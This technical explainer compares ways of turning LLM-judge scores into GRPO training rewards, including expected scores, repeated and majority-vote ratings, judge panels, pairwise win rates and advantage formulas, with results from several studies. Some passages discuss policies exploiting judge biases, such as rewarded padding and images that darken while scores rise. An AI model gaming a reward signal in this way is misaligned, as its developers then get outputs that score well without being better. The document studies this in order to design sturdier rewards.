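*JudgeMoE* tested more recent judges, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Here too, expected scores matched human rankings more closely than the most likely scores did in most runs. None of the five score ranges the study tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was reliably best, and each came first for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

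Kwok and colleagues tested a judge on long records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. Its whole-number scores tied 27% of the time. The successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of pairs when they used only the most likely score token, and in 77.5% when they used the probabilities of 20 score tokens. The judge saw both attempts in one prompt, so this result is less direct evidence about pointwise scores.

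### What reasoning does to the distribution

A judge that writes an explanation before scoring usually has a narrower distribution over scores. In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench test, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was about 0.8 points on the 1 to 9 scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

Despite this narrowing, the judge may give a different score if called again. Suppose half of a judge's explanations mention a factual error in the response. After those explanations, the judge puts 95% probability on a score of 5, and after the others, it puts 95% on an 8. Repeated calls will then often differ by three points, even though each distribution looks confident. The token probabilities describe the uncertainty that remains after one explanation, so estimating the judge's overall expected score requires several explanations.

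Reasoning therefore makes token probabilities much less useful. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of pointwise scores on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points with the mean and by 1.4 points with the most likely score. But almost all of that gain came from the small judges. GPT-4o improved by only 0.6 points with the mean and lost 1.1 points with the most likely score.

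The explanations were also short, and the study used a single prompt for each format. Current judges can reason at much greater length, and many have been trained to reason, so these results are weak evidence for turning reasoning off in a strong judge. They more strongly support checking that token probabilities still vary after reasoning before combining the two.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared GRPO training runs in which the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. The judge decided whether each response met each criterion. In 12 of 16 comparisons, policies did best or tied for best when the critique came after the verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge unless the judge writes it after the verdict.

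The benefit was clearest with a 3-billion-parameter judge. On one science benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 0.302 with the critique first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 with the critique last. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the three scores were 0.334, 0.332 and 0.334. The training used plain verdicts instead of token probabilities, so a narrower distribution cannot directly explain the difference. Still, the results suggest that a short critique before the verdict helps less than developers might assume.

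### When tied groups start to count

Expected scores almost never tie. A group in which every response gets an 8 might have expected scores of 7.97, 7.98, 7.99, 8.00, 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03. Their standard deviation is about 0.019, so group normalisation turns this spread into advantages from −1.60 to +1.60.

Whether this helps depends on how often such small differences favor the better response. Among pairs tied on the most likely score, the mean favored the worse response 28% of the time for GPT-4o and 31% for Llama. If each pair formed its own group, the worse response would get an advantage of +1 in those cases. But correct choices outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, so on average these pairs would push the policy toward better responses, whereas ties would provide no training signal.

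That ratio is probably optimistic for training. People had identified a better response in each benchmark pair, whereas eight samples from one policy may hardly differ. Mean scores may separate such similar samples poorly. In Wang and colleagues' data, when GPT-4o's mean scores on the 1 to 99 scale rounded to the same whole number, the higher mean identified the better response only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Only about 90 pairs were this close, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. Llama's figure was 61%.

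Using expected scores also changes which of the judge's errors affect the policy. Suppose padding a response moves two percentage points of the judge's probability from 8 to 9. The most likely score is still 8, so a policy trained on that score gets no reward for padding. A single sampled rating reflects the preference, but the sampling noise is much larger. The expected score rises by 0.02 points with no sampling noise, and if the responses in a group are otherwise identical, group normalisation turns that difference into a full-sized reward for padding.

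*UniWorld-V2* reports this problem in training an image editing model. The model produces a group of images for an instruction such as turning a car red, and a language model that accepts images rates each one without reasoning. Often nearly every edit in a group succeeds. *UniWorld-V2* found that dividing by the standard deviation in these cases exaggerated insignificant differences, so it discards any group with a high mean reward and a low variance. It keeps groups with uniformly poor results, because even a small improvement there may be worth learning.

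Training with this method raised the open FLUX.1 Kontext model's score on ImgEdit, an image-editing benchmark, from 3.71 to 4.02, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Qwen-Image-Edit rose from 4.35 to 4.48. These runs show that expected scores can work as a reward, but the gains come from the whole method and can't be credited to expected scores alone. The runs also used a training algorithm for image models instead of GRPO. A filter like this needs thresholds that suit the judge. Thresholds that are too strict discard real differences among good responses, which a policy late in training still has to learn.

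*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested finer rewards more directly by comparing true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings and the share of fully tied groups in seven. They produced a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge but only three of eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

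GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four of its settings, as measured by agreement with the majority view of three stronger models. But ratings were more repeatable in most settings, so the policies may have gained more from extra distinctions and steadier scores than they lost from individual mistakes. The experiment used ordinary ratings, and many of the differences between policies were small. It still suggests that breaking ties is worthwhile when the judge is fairly capable and may do harm when it is weak.

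Kwok and colleagues used expected scores as an additional learning signal in two domains. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems was about 1.1 times as sample-efficient as the baseline. On simulated robot tasks, with a different learning algorithm, sample efficiency was about 1.8 times the baseline's. The mathematics result is more relevant here, but a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so the result isn't evidence about tasks where a judge is the only source of reward.

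### Averaging repeated judgements

Repeated ratings work with any judge, including one that reasons or hides its probabilities. If the random errors in k ratings are independent, each with variance n², the variance of their average is n²/k. The formula from the previous section then becomes

correlation of advantage with true quality ≈ t / √(t² + n²/k)

where t is again the standard deviation of true quality within the group. With t = 0.5 and n = 1, the correlation rises from 0.45 with one rating to 0.71 with four and 0.89 with sixteen.

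Averaging does not reduce systematic error. Suppose the judge's scores also depend on features unrelated to quality, which shift the scores within a group by a standard deviation of b. This adds b² under the square root for any k. The table uses b = 0.5 for the biased judge and assumes 64 prompts with eight responses each.

| Ratings per response (k) | Judge calls per training step | Correlation, random error only | Correlation, with systematic error |
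|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Even with unlimited calls, the biased judge only does as well as the unbiased judge does with four. The first few repeats also improve the correlation by far the most per call. Going from one rating to four takes about 1,500 extra calls and adds 0.26 to the unbiased judge's correlation, while going from 16 to 32 takes about 8,200 and adds 0.05.

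Averaging becomes less effective as the policy's responses grow more alike. If t falls to 0.1, sixteen ratings raise the correlation only from 0.10 to 0.37. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to judge more responses once each, especially since random errors also partly cancel across prompts. Which option needs less compute depends on whether generating a response takes more compute than judging one.

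DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a 27-billion-parameter judge called DeepSeek-GRM and used it to study repeated judgement in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each prompt, the judge writes evaluation principles, critiques the responses and gives each one a score from 1 to 10. It repeats this k times, with the responses in a new order each time, and the program adds up each response's scores. The paper calls this voting, but the sum is k times the average, so group normalisation would produce the same advantages from either.

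The judge's overall score on four reward-model benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Part of that rise only offsets the randomness of sampling. The same judge scored 69.9 with a single call that always took the most likely token, and using 32 samples improved on that by 1.1 points.

Filtering the critiques helped more than sampling more of them. The DeepSeek team trained a second model to recognise sound critiques and kept only the half it rated highest. This raised the result to 72.0 with eight samples and 72.8 with 32. Filtering can remove a critique based on a bad principle, which averaging would include in the score.

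The team also trained a more conventional LLM judge from the same base model, using the DeepSeek-GRM training data that suited it. For that judge, eight samples raised the score from 67.0 to 67.6, and weighting them by token probability gave 68.1. All of these are benchmark results. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave using such judges in online reinforcement learning to future work, so their study does not show how much a policy would gain from the extra judge calls.

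Repeated judgements help more when they differ in useful ways. In Kwok and colleagues' agent tests, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with sixteen. Scoring three criteria separately and combining the scores reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for a single criterion. This agrees with the earlier finding that varying the rubric's order improves scores more than repeating the same prompt.

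### Majority voting with up to 32 calls

A developer can also combine repeated ratings by taking the most common one. Suppose response A receives 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9, while response B receives 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Their averages are 7.875 and 8.25, but a majority vote gives both an 8. As the number of ratings grows, the vote converges to the judge's most likely score. Majority voting therefore uses many calls to get roughly the same scores, and the same ties, that a non-reasoning judge gives in one call at temperature 0.

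Taking a vote across repeated scores protects against outliers. If a judge gives a response seven 8s and a mistaken 1, the average drops to 7.125 while the vote remains 8. But if a broken requirement earns an automatic 1 and only one call in eight detects a real violation, the vote discards the only correct rating.

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with majority votes over 1, 8, 16 and 32 ratings per response. They used a variant of GRPO called MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model on 805 prompts, with a correction for length.

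The win rate was 53.2% with one rating and 54.6% with 16, the best result for plain MaxRL. It dipped slightly with 32. Sampling error on 805 comparisons is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gain could be chance. Each step with 32 ratings needed 16,384 judge calls instead of 512. Single-rating steps in the same project took about 30 to 36 seconds, depending on the policy and the advantage formula.

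The reward during training rose from 7.93 with one rating to 8.32 with eight, then levelled off. Majority voting could raise the reward without any improvement in the policy, because it changes what the reward measures. For example, a response that gets an 8 on 90% of calls and a 1 on the other 10% has an average single rating of 7.3, but its majority vote is nearly always 8.

Changing the advantage formula improved results more than adding judge calls. With one rating per response, the two versions of ODRPO, which splits the score into ordinal thresholds, reached win rates of 56.9% and 57.2%, both above the best result from voting with MaxRL. One version improved further with more ratings, reaching 59.8% with 32 per response.

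These runs give little support for large majority votes, but they don't show whether averaging would help. Patel and colleagues took the most common rating in every run with repeated calls, so an average of the same ratings might have preserved distinctions that the vote erased. Noise may also do more damage in standard GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation, than in MaxRL, which does not.

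### Combining several judges

Averaging repeated scores from one judge does not remove that judge's preferences, so some developers combine different models. *JudgeMoE* combines the score distributions of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. A small neural network, trained on human ratings, sets each judge's weight for each example. The method then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each score, rescales the results to add up to 1, and calculates one expected score.

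Pooling judges' score distributions with a geometric mean gives a confident judge more influence than averaging their expected scores. Suppose one judge puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, and another puts 99% on 8 and 1% on 9. Their expected scores are 8.40 and 8.01, which average about 8.2. An equally weighted geometric mean of the two distributions has an expected score of 8.08, because the second judge's near-zero probability sharply lowers the pooled probability of a 9. The second judge's extra influence is useful if its confidence is justified and harmful otherwise.

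Combining the judges was worthwhile only when some counted more than others. Across ten test conditions, giving the six judges equal weight produced an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each condition. Learned weights raised the correlation to 0.383, but the lead over the best single judge could be due to chance. With six more conditions, learned weights beat the best single judge in 12 of 16, by an average of 0.039. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer would not know in advance which judge would do best.

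A weak judge can make a pool perform worse even when the weights are learned. In one translation test, the full pool's correlation was 0.038. Keeping only the two best judges and retraining the weights raised it to 0.165, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. In another test, a specialised translation metric called COMET reached 0.433 by itself, but a pool that combined it with the language models reached 0.162.

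Panels also average out less error than their size suggests, because judges make similar mistakes. The correlation between the errors of the six judges averaged 0.78. If m judges have equal error variance and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of the variance. For six judges and a correlation of 0.78, that is about 82%, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring it below 78%.

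The shared error that matters for GRPO may be smaller than the correlation between the judges' errors implies. Liu, James and colleagues measured errors against human ratings, so a mistaken human rating looks like an error that all six judges share. The correlation also rises if every judge is too harsh on all the answers to a prompt, but group normalisation removes that harshness. A shared preference for longer or more confident answers within the group would remain after normalisation, however many judges a developer added.

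## Comparing responses with each other instead of scoring them alone

GRPO uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, yet most LLM judges rate each response without seeing the others. A developer can instead show the judge two or more responses and ask which is better. The judge can then prefer an answer because it includes a fact the other leaves out, without having to score it as an 8 or a 9. The training code must then convert these verdicts into one reward per response.

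### From comparisons to rewards

The most thorough method has the judge compare every pair of responses in the group. A response's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

w_i = (number of comparisons that response i wins) / (G − 1)

In a group of eight, a response that beats four of the other seven has a win rate of 4/7, or 0.57. GRPO then normalises the win rates like any other reward.

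A group contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of judge calls. To use fewer calls, the judge can compare each response with a single pivot, which can be a response picked at random from the group or a reference answer from outside it, such as one written by a stronger model. If the judge only names the winner, the comparisons show only whether each response is better or worse than the pivot. In a group of eight, a randomly picked pivot has a one in four chance of being the best or the worst response, in which case the other seven all tie.

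In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round. With eight responses and one point per win, the rewards are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The rewards depend partly on the draw, because the second-best response has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round. If it does, it gets a reward of 0, the same as the worst response, and an advantage of −0.83. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses tournament-based ranking to train agents on open-ended tasks.

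The judge can also rank or score the whole group in one call, as DeepSeek-GRM does. A single call takes little compute, but the judge has to consider eight or sixteen responses at once. Using sets of three is a compromise between making fewer calls and giving the judge fewer responses per call.

The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt. The number in brackets applies when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

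| Method | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each response with an outside reference | 8 (16) | 16 (32) |
| Compare each response with a pivot from the group | 7 (14) | 15 (30) |
| Knockout tournament | 7 (14) | 15 (30) |
| Compare all pairs | 28 (56) | 120 (240) |
| Score all sets of three | 56 | 560 |
| Rank the whole group at once | 1 | 1 |

For a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 3,584 judge calls, while scoring each response alone takes 512. Each pairwise call is also longer because its prompt contains two responses.

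A specialised comparison model can require much less computation. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator for driving scenes and compared all pairs among 16 candidate videos. Their comparison model first converts each picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers, so only a small final network runs for every pair.

### Order effects

Judges may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose eight responses are equally good, the judge picks the first of any two 60% of the time, and the code always puts the lower-numbered response first. Response 1 comes first in all seven of its comparisons, so its expected win rate is 60%, while Response 8 never comes first and has an expected win rate of 40%. The policy can't learn to exploit this bias because the numbering has nothing to do with quality, but the bias still adds noise to the rewards.

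Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the position bias but requires twice as many judgments. Some developers count a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagree, while others average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. The model in *ReinDriveGen* combines both orders in its formula, so the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A always add to 1.

The order in which the judge sees the two answers matters less when every response is compared with the same reference. If the reference always comes second, any bias toward the first position helps all the responses, and group normalisation removes a benefit that is equal for all. A strong bias can still do harm if the judge outputs only a winner, because every response may then beat the reference and receive the same reward.

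### Conflicting verdicts and cycles

Comparisons often disagree with the same judge's scores. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this on 10,800 pairs of answers to chat questions. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers also checked whether comparisons within sets of four and five answers contradicted each other.

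| Judge | Pairs where scores and comparison conflict | Inconsistent sets of four | Inconsistent sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

These conflicts include tied scores as well as reversals. If two answers both score 4 and one wins the comparison, the pair counts as a conflict, though the comparison may be adding useful information. Using expected scores on a 100-point scale reduced the share of conflicts to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining conflicts may be pairs that tied in the comparison, since decimal scores almost never tie.

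A judge's comparisons can also contradict one another. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Most of the inconsistencies in *TrustJudge* involved ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that detects large differences but misses small ones would be expected to produce this pattern. Adding up the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses, instead of comparing two separate verdicts, reduced the share of inconsistent sets of five responses from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o.

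Training groups usually have more than five responses, so they have more chances to contain a contradiction. Five responses contain 10 sets of three, while eight contain 56. If contradictions arose independently in each set of three, GPT-4o's 24.3% rate for groups of five would rise to roughly 80% for groups of eight, and the 6.0% rate would rise to roughly 30%. These are only rough estimates because contradictions in overlapping sets are not independent.

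Win rates handle cycles fairly well. If three responses form a cycle, each wins one of its two comparisons, so their rewards tie and the update favours none of them. In a knockout tournament among the same three, the winner is whichever response skips the first round. Comparing all pairs requires more comparisons than a knockout, but makes the rewards depend less on chance pairings.

### Pref-GRPO

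The most detailed of these experiments with win rates comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on about 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. In one run, the model UnifiedReward scored each image alone. Its scores rose steadily during training while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2 as the scoring model, image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became severely oversaturated.

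Wang and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which enlarges trivial gaps between scores (the "illusory advantage" mentioned earlier). Images made from the same prompt look alike and often receive nearly equal scores. In their method, Pref-GRPO, a second model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of these images, and each image's win rate is its reward.

As a control, they also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, with an image winning a comparison if its score was higher. This kept the judge the same and changed only the form of the reward.

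| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

UniGenBench, from the same paper, checks whether images match specific details of 600 prompts. Gemini-2.5-Pro marks the images, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled judgements. GenEval is an older test of features such as object counts and positions, and PickScore is a separate measure of image quality.

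The benchmark scores suggest that most of the gain comes from the dedicated pairwise judge, although Wang and colleagues conclude that optimising relative preferences is "the key stabilizing factor" and that the judge strengthens its effect. Switching from scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench (12%), 26% of the gain on GenEval and 21% of the gain on PickScore. The study reports no variation between training runs, so a difference of 0.70 could be due to chance.

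The rest of the gain came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images directly but is also a different model that may be better at judging images. No run in the comparison had UnifiedReward-Think score images one at a time, so the results don't separate the effect of comparing images from the effect of changing models.

The claim has more support on stability than on benchmark performance. Sample images from the control run darken much less than those from the run with ordinary scores. But win rates computed from scores keep the images in the same order, so if UnifiedReward scores a darker image higher, that image still gets the higher win rate. The control therefore changes how strongly training rewards darkness but doesn't remove the preference for it, so it may slow the darkening without stopping it.

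### Variance, order and spacing

Wang and colleagues' explanation is partly that win rates have a larger variance than clustered scores because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. In GRPO, the larger variance cannot help by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, removes any difference in overall spread. They also derive that the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ, but the derivation holds the gaps between rewards fixed. When scores cluster, those gaps shrink together with σ. Win rates based on trivial differences therefore produce updates as large as the scores do.

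The order and spacing of the rewards can still matter. The table compares each response's advantage when the reward is its score with its advantage when the reward is a win rate computed from those scores. Responses are listed from worst to best.

| Scores | Advantages from the scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7.97, 7.98, 7.99, 8.00, 8.01, 8.02, 8.03, 8.04 | −1.53, −1.09, −0.65, −0.22, +0.22, +0.65, +1.09, +1.53 | The same |
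| 3.0, 7.7, 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 | −2.63, +0.20, +0.26, +0.32, +0.38, +0.44, +0.50, +0.56 | −1.53, −1.09, −0.65, −0.22, +0.22, +0.65, +1.09, +1.53 |

In the first group, the standard deviation of the win rates is about 14 times that of the scores, but each response has the same advantage with either. In the second group, which has one very poor response, using win rates changes the update a lot. It reduces the penalty on the poor response and discourages three of the good responses that the scores would have encouraged.

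A full ranking of eight responses always produces these evenly spaced advantages, which never exceed 1.53 in either direction, compared with a limit of 2.65 for ordinary scores. If one image in a group has a feature that the judge greatly overrates, win rates therefore reward that image less than ordinary scores would. This could explain why the images darkened less in the control run, although the study does not test it.

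The disadvantage is that a ranking also separates responses of equal quality. A judge that gives whole-number scores might rate all eight responses 8, which produces no reward-driven update. If the judge must instead name a winner in every pair, the eight responses share 28 wins, an average of 3.5 each. Wins are whole numbers, so the responses can't all have the same win rate. GRPO then turns the difference into a full-sized update, even if every verdict was random.

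Allowing ties helps, but the code needs a sensible rule for counting them. In a group of eight responses scored 7, 8 (six times) and 9, counting each tie as half a win gives advantages of −2, 0 and +2, the same as the scores do. Pref-GRPO's formula counts only outright wins, so it would give −0.79 to the worst response, −0.30 to the six in the middle and +2.61 to the best. That top advantage is well above the maximum possible in a full ranking without ties.

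Zhang and colleagues count a win only if their comparison model gives it a probability above 85%. If no candidate among the 16 clearly beats another, all of them tie with a win rate of zero. The threshold prevents candidates from being ranked on uncertain comparisons, provided that the model's confidence reflects how often it is right. The earlier calibration results showed that an LLM judge can also be very confident when it is wrong.

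Comparisons can also remove errors that shift all the ratings for one prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for reward models that learn from differences between numerical ratings instead of the ratings themselves. But in linear models, using differences can also make the estimates more variable, so neither method is always better. GRPO already removes the same kind of shift from a pointwise judge's scores during policy training, because it subtracts the group's mean.

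### Noise and time in Pref-GRPO

Wang and colleagues also tested their method with a less reliable judge by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 70.12. Both were still clearly better than the results obtained with UnifiedReward's scores.

This test is easier than it may appear, because random reversals shrink the expected gaps between win rates by a fifth and group normalisation undoes the shrinking. Each win rate also averages seven verdicts, which cancels much of the remaining noise. For a fully ranked group of eight, the noisy win rates would still correlate at about 0.92 with the clean ones. Systematic errors would not cancel, because a judge that favours dark images will favour them in all seven comparisons. The test therefore supports the method's robustness to random error but provides little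 evidence about exploitation.

Comparing all pairs added less time than one would expect from the number of calls. The next table shows the time per training step with four GPUs reserved for the reward model.

| Images per prompt | Pointwise requests | Time | Pairwise requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

At 16 images, 7.5 times as many requests took 4.4 times as long, because the server handles many requests in parallel. These steps covered four prompts, so 112 requests is 28 per prompt, and the judge saw each pair in only one order. The increase in time may be larger for text training if responses are long or the judge reasons at length, since a request containing two long responses takes more time to process.

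### Pairs and triplets in text training

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared pointwise, pivot, pairwise and triplet rewards in the same training setup. The experiment used 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, not math problems. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, generated eight responses per prompt, and an untrained copy of the same model judged them.

The judge scored every response it saw from 0 to 10, and a response's reward was its average score over all the calls in which it appeared, not its win rate. The comparison therefore tests whether a judge scores better when it can see other responses. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length.

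| Judge's task | Calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Score one response | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Score a response and a pivot | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Score all pairs | 28 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Score all triplets | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Pairs did better than single responses on all three measures. The clearest difference is on the hard prompts, where the margins of error are below one point. Training on pointwise scores brought no improvement there over the untrained model, while pairs raised the win rate by about two points and triplets by almost four. On creative writing, the margins are about 1.5 points and the trained policies mostly overlap. Triplets used twice as many calls as pairs and did worse on two of the three measures. (The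 paper also describes judging each pair in both orders, which would double the 28 calls, but its results table counts each pair once.)

More judge calls could explain part of the improvement. Each response received one score in the pointwise run, seven in the pairwise run and 21 in the triplet run, and averaging reduces random error even when the judge sees only one response at a time. With the 28 calls used in the pairwise run, a pointwise judge could score each response three or four times. In the earlier example of an unbiased judge, this would raise the correlation between advantages and quality from 0.45 to about 0.68. Aggarwal and colleagues did not include a pointwise run with repeated scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether comparing responses works better than scoring each one repeatedly with the same number of calls.

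The weak result for the pivot fits this explanation. Each response other than the pivot received only two scores, and the policy did only slightly better than with pointwise scores. On AlpacaEval without the length correction, it did worse (42.8% compared with 46.2%). Using a pivot to save calls may therefore lose much of the benefit of comparison.

### Small judges

Developers often choose a small judge to save time, so it matters whether comparison helps weak judges most. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, tested three small models as judges of explanations for correct answers. Some explanations contained real reasoning, while others came from a model that had already been given the answer and tended to make up a justification for it. Gemini-3.1-Pro labeled the explanations as good or bad.

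| Judge | Accuracy when judging one explanation | AUROC with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 78.4% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. The two columns can't be compared directly because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the judge sets the cutoff between good and bad. A judge that calls almost everything good can have an accuracy near 50% and still rank explanations well. The first two judges may therefore be better at pointwise ranking than the table suggests, and Qwen3-4B shows no sign of a benefit from comparison.

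The training results are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical and medical questions after deliberately exposing it to the answers. They tried several rewards, including one based only on the final answer and formatting.

| Reward | Average accuracy after mathematics training | Average accuracy after medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| With pointwise scores for the reasoning | 52.8% | 47.8% |
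| With Pref-GRPO's comparisons within the group | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| With comparisons against answer-aware responses | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Pref-GRPO's comparisons did better than pointwise scores on both sets of tests, but worse than training without a judge. An unreliable judge can easily do more harm than good on these questions because a program can already check the answers, which isn't possible for condolence letters.

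The last row shows the method Lin and colleagues propose. For each prompt, the policy also writes eight reference responses after seeing the correct answer. The judge compares each correct normal response with these references, and the response earns a bonus if it wins more than half of its comparisons. This may work better because the references contain an obvious flaw, which makes the comparison easier for a small judge. Making the bonus all-or-nothing also helped. Accuracy on a medical validation set was about 62%, compared with 58.3% when the reward used the win rate itself.

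Lin and colleagues report fewer cycles with these references than with direct comparisons between normal responses. Part of the reduction comes from how they count cycles. When they test a set of three that includes a reference, they rank the two normal responses by their win rates against all the references instead of having the judge compare them, so there are fewer judgments that could contradict each other.

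The method also takes a lot of compute. If all eight normal responses are correct, the judge has to make 64 comparisons per prompt, or 128 if it compares each pair in both orders, and the policy has to generate twice as many responses.

### Choosing the reference in QUEST

Comparison with one outside reference needs far fewer calls, but it works only if the reference is about as good as the policy's responses. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in *QUEST* while training agents that search the web and write long reports. They tried two scoring methods that failed before finding one that worked.

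In the first setup, the judge marked each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, without seeing another report. About half of the scores were close to the maximum, which made good and poor reports very hard to tell apart. In the second, the judge compared each of the agent's reports with one from a stronger teacher model and returned a win, a tie or a loss. Early in training, the agent's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so nearly every comparison was a loss.

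The final method keeps the reference report but asks for more than a winner. The judge reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The code combines these into an overall score J for each report and calculates

relative score = J(agent's report) / (J(agent's report) + J(reference report))

A relative score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. The code then converts the relative score into one of five rewards.

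| Relative score | Agent's score as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 or above | 100% or more | 1 |

A report that loses to the reference can now earn partial credit, so the agent can learn before it is able to match the reference. Reports in the same band get the same reward, so very small differences between them don't affect the update. A small difference that crosses a boundary still changes the reward by 0.25, and if the other reports in the group tie, normalisation turns that step into a full-sized advantage.

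Xie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning substantially improved the agent's performance on open-ended tasks. It is unknown how much the scoring method contributed, because the reward also included a check of the report's citations and they did not train complete agents with the two rejected methods. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse reports without a separate reward, but it was unstable and brought no improvement. They suspect that long reports differ in too many ways for one overall preference to be reliable. The same problem could affect win rates on such reports.

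A fixed reference can also become too weak as the policy improves. Under QUEST's scheme, every report that matches or beats the reference earns the maximum for quality. If the agent's reports consistently do so, their quality scores tie at the maximum again, and the developer needs a better reference or has to compare the reports with one another.

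## Advantage formulas that use ranks, thresholds or noise estimates

A developer can also keep the same judge and change the formula that turns its scores into advantages. This takes almost no extra computation, and much of the research on it is about preventing one outlier score from distorting the advantages of a whole group.

Suppose a judge scores eight responses 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 2, but the 2 should have been an 8. The table shows GRPO's advantages with and without this mistake.

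| Score of the last response | The other four 8s | The 9s | The last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 (mistaken) | +0.17 | +0.63 | −2.59 |

The mistake penalizes the last response and also makes the update encourage four responses that it should discourage. It shrinks the difference in advantage between a score of 9 and a score of 8 from 2.07 to 0.46.

### Dropping the standard deviation

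The simplest change is to subtract the group's mean and stop there:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this formula as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". The paper objects to dividing by the standard deviation because, with right-or-wrong rewards, this gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, since that division reduces the penalty per token for long, bad responses.

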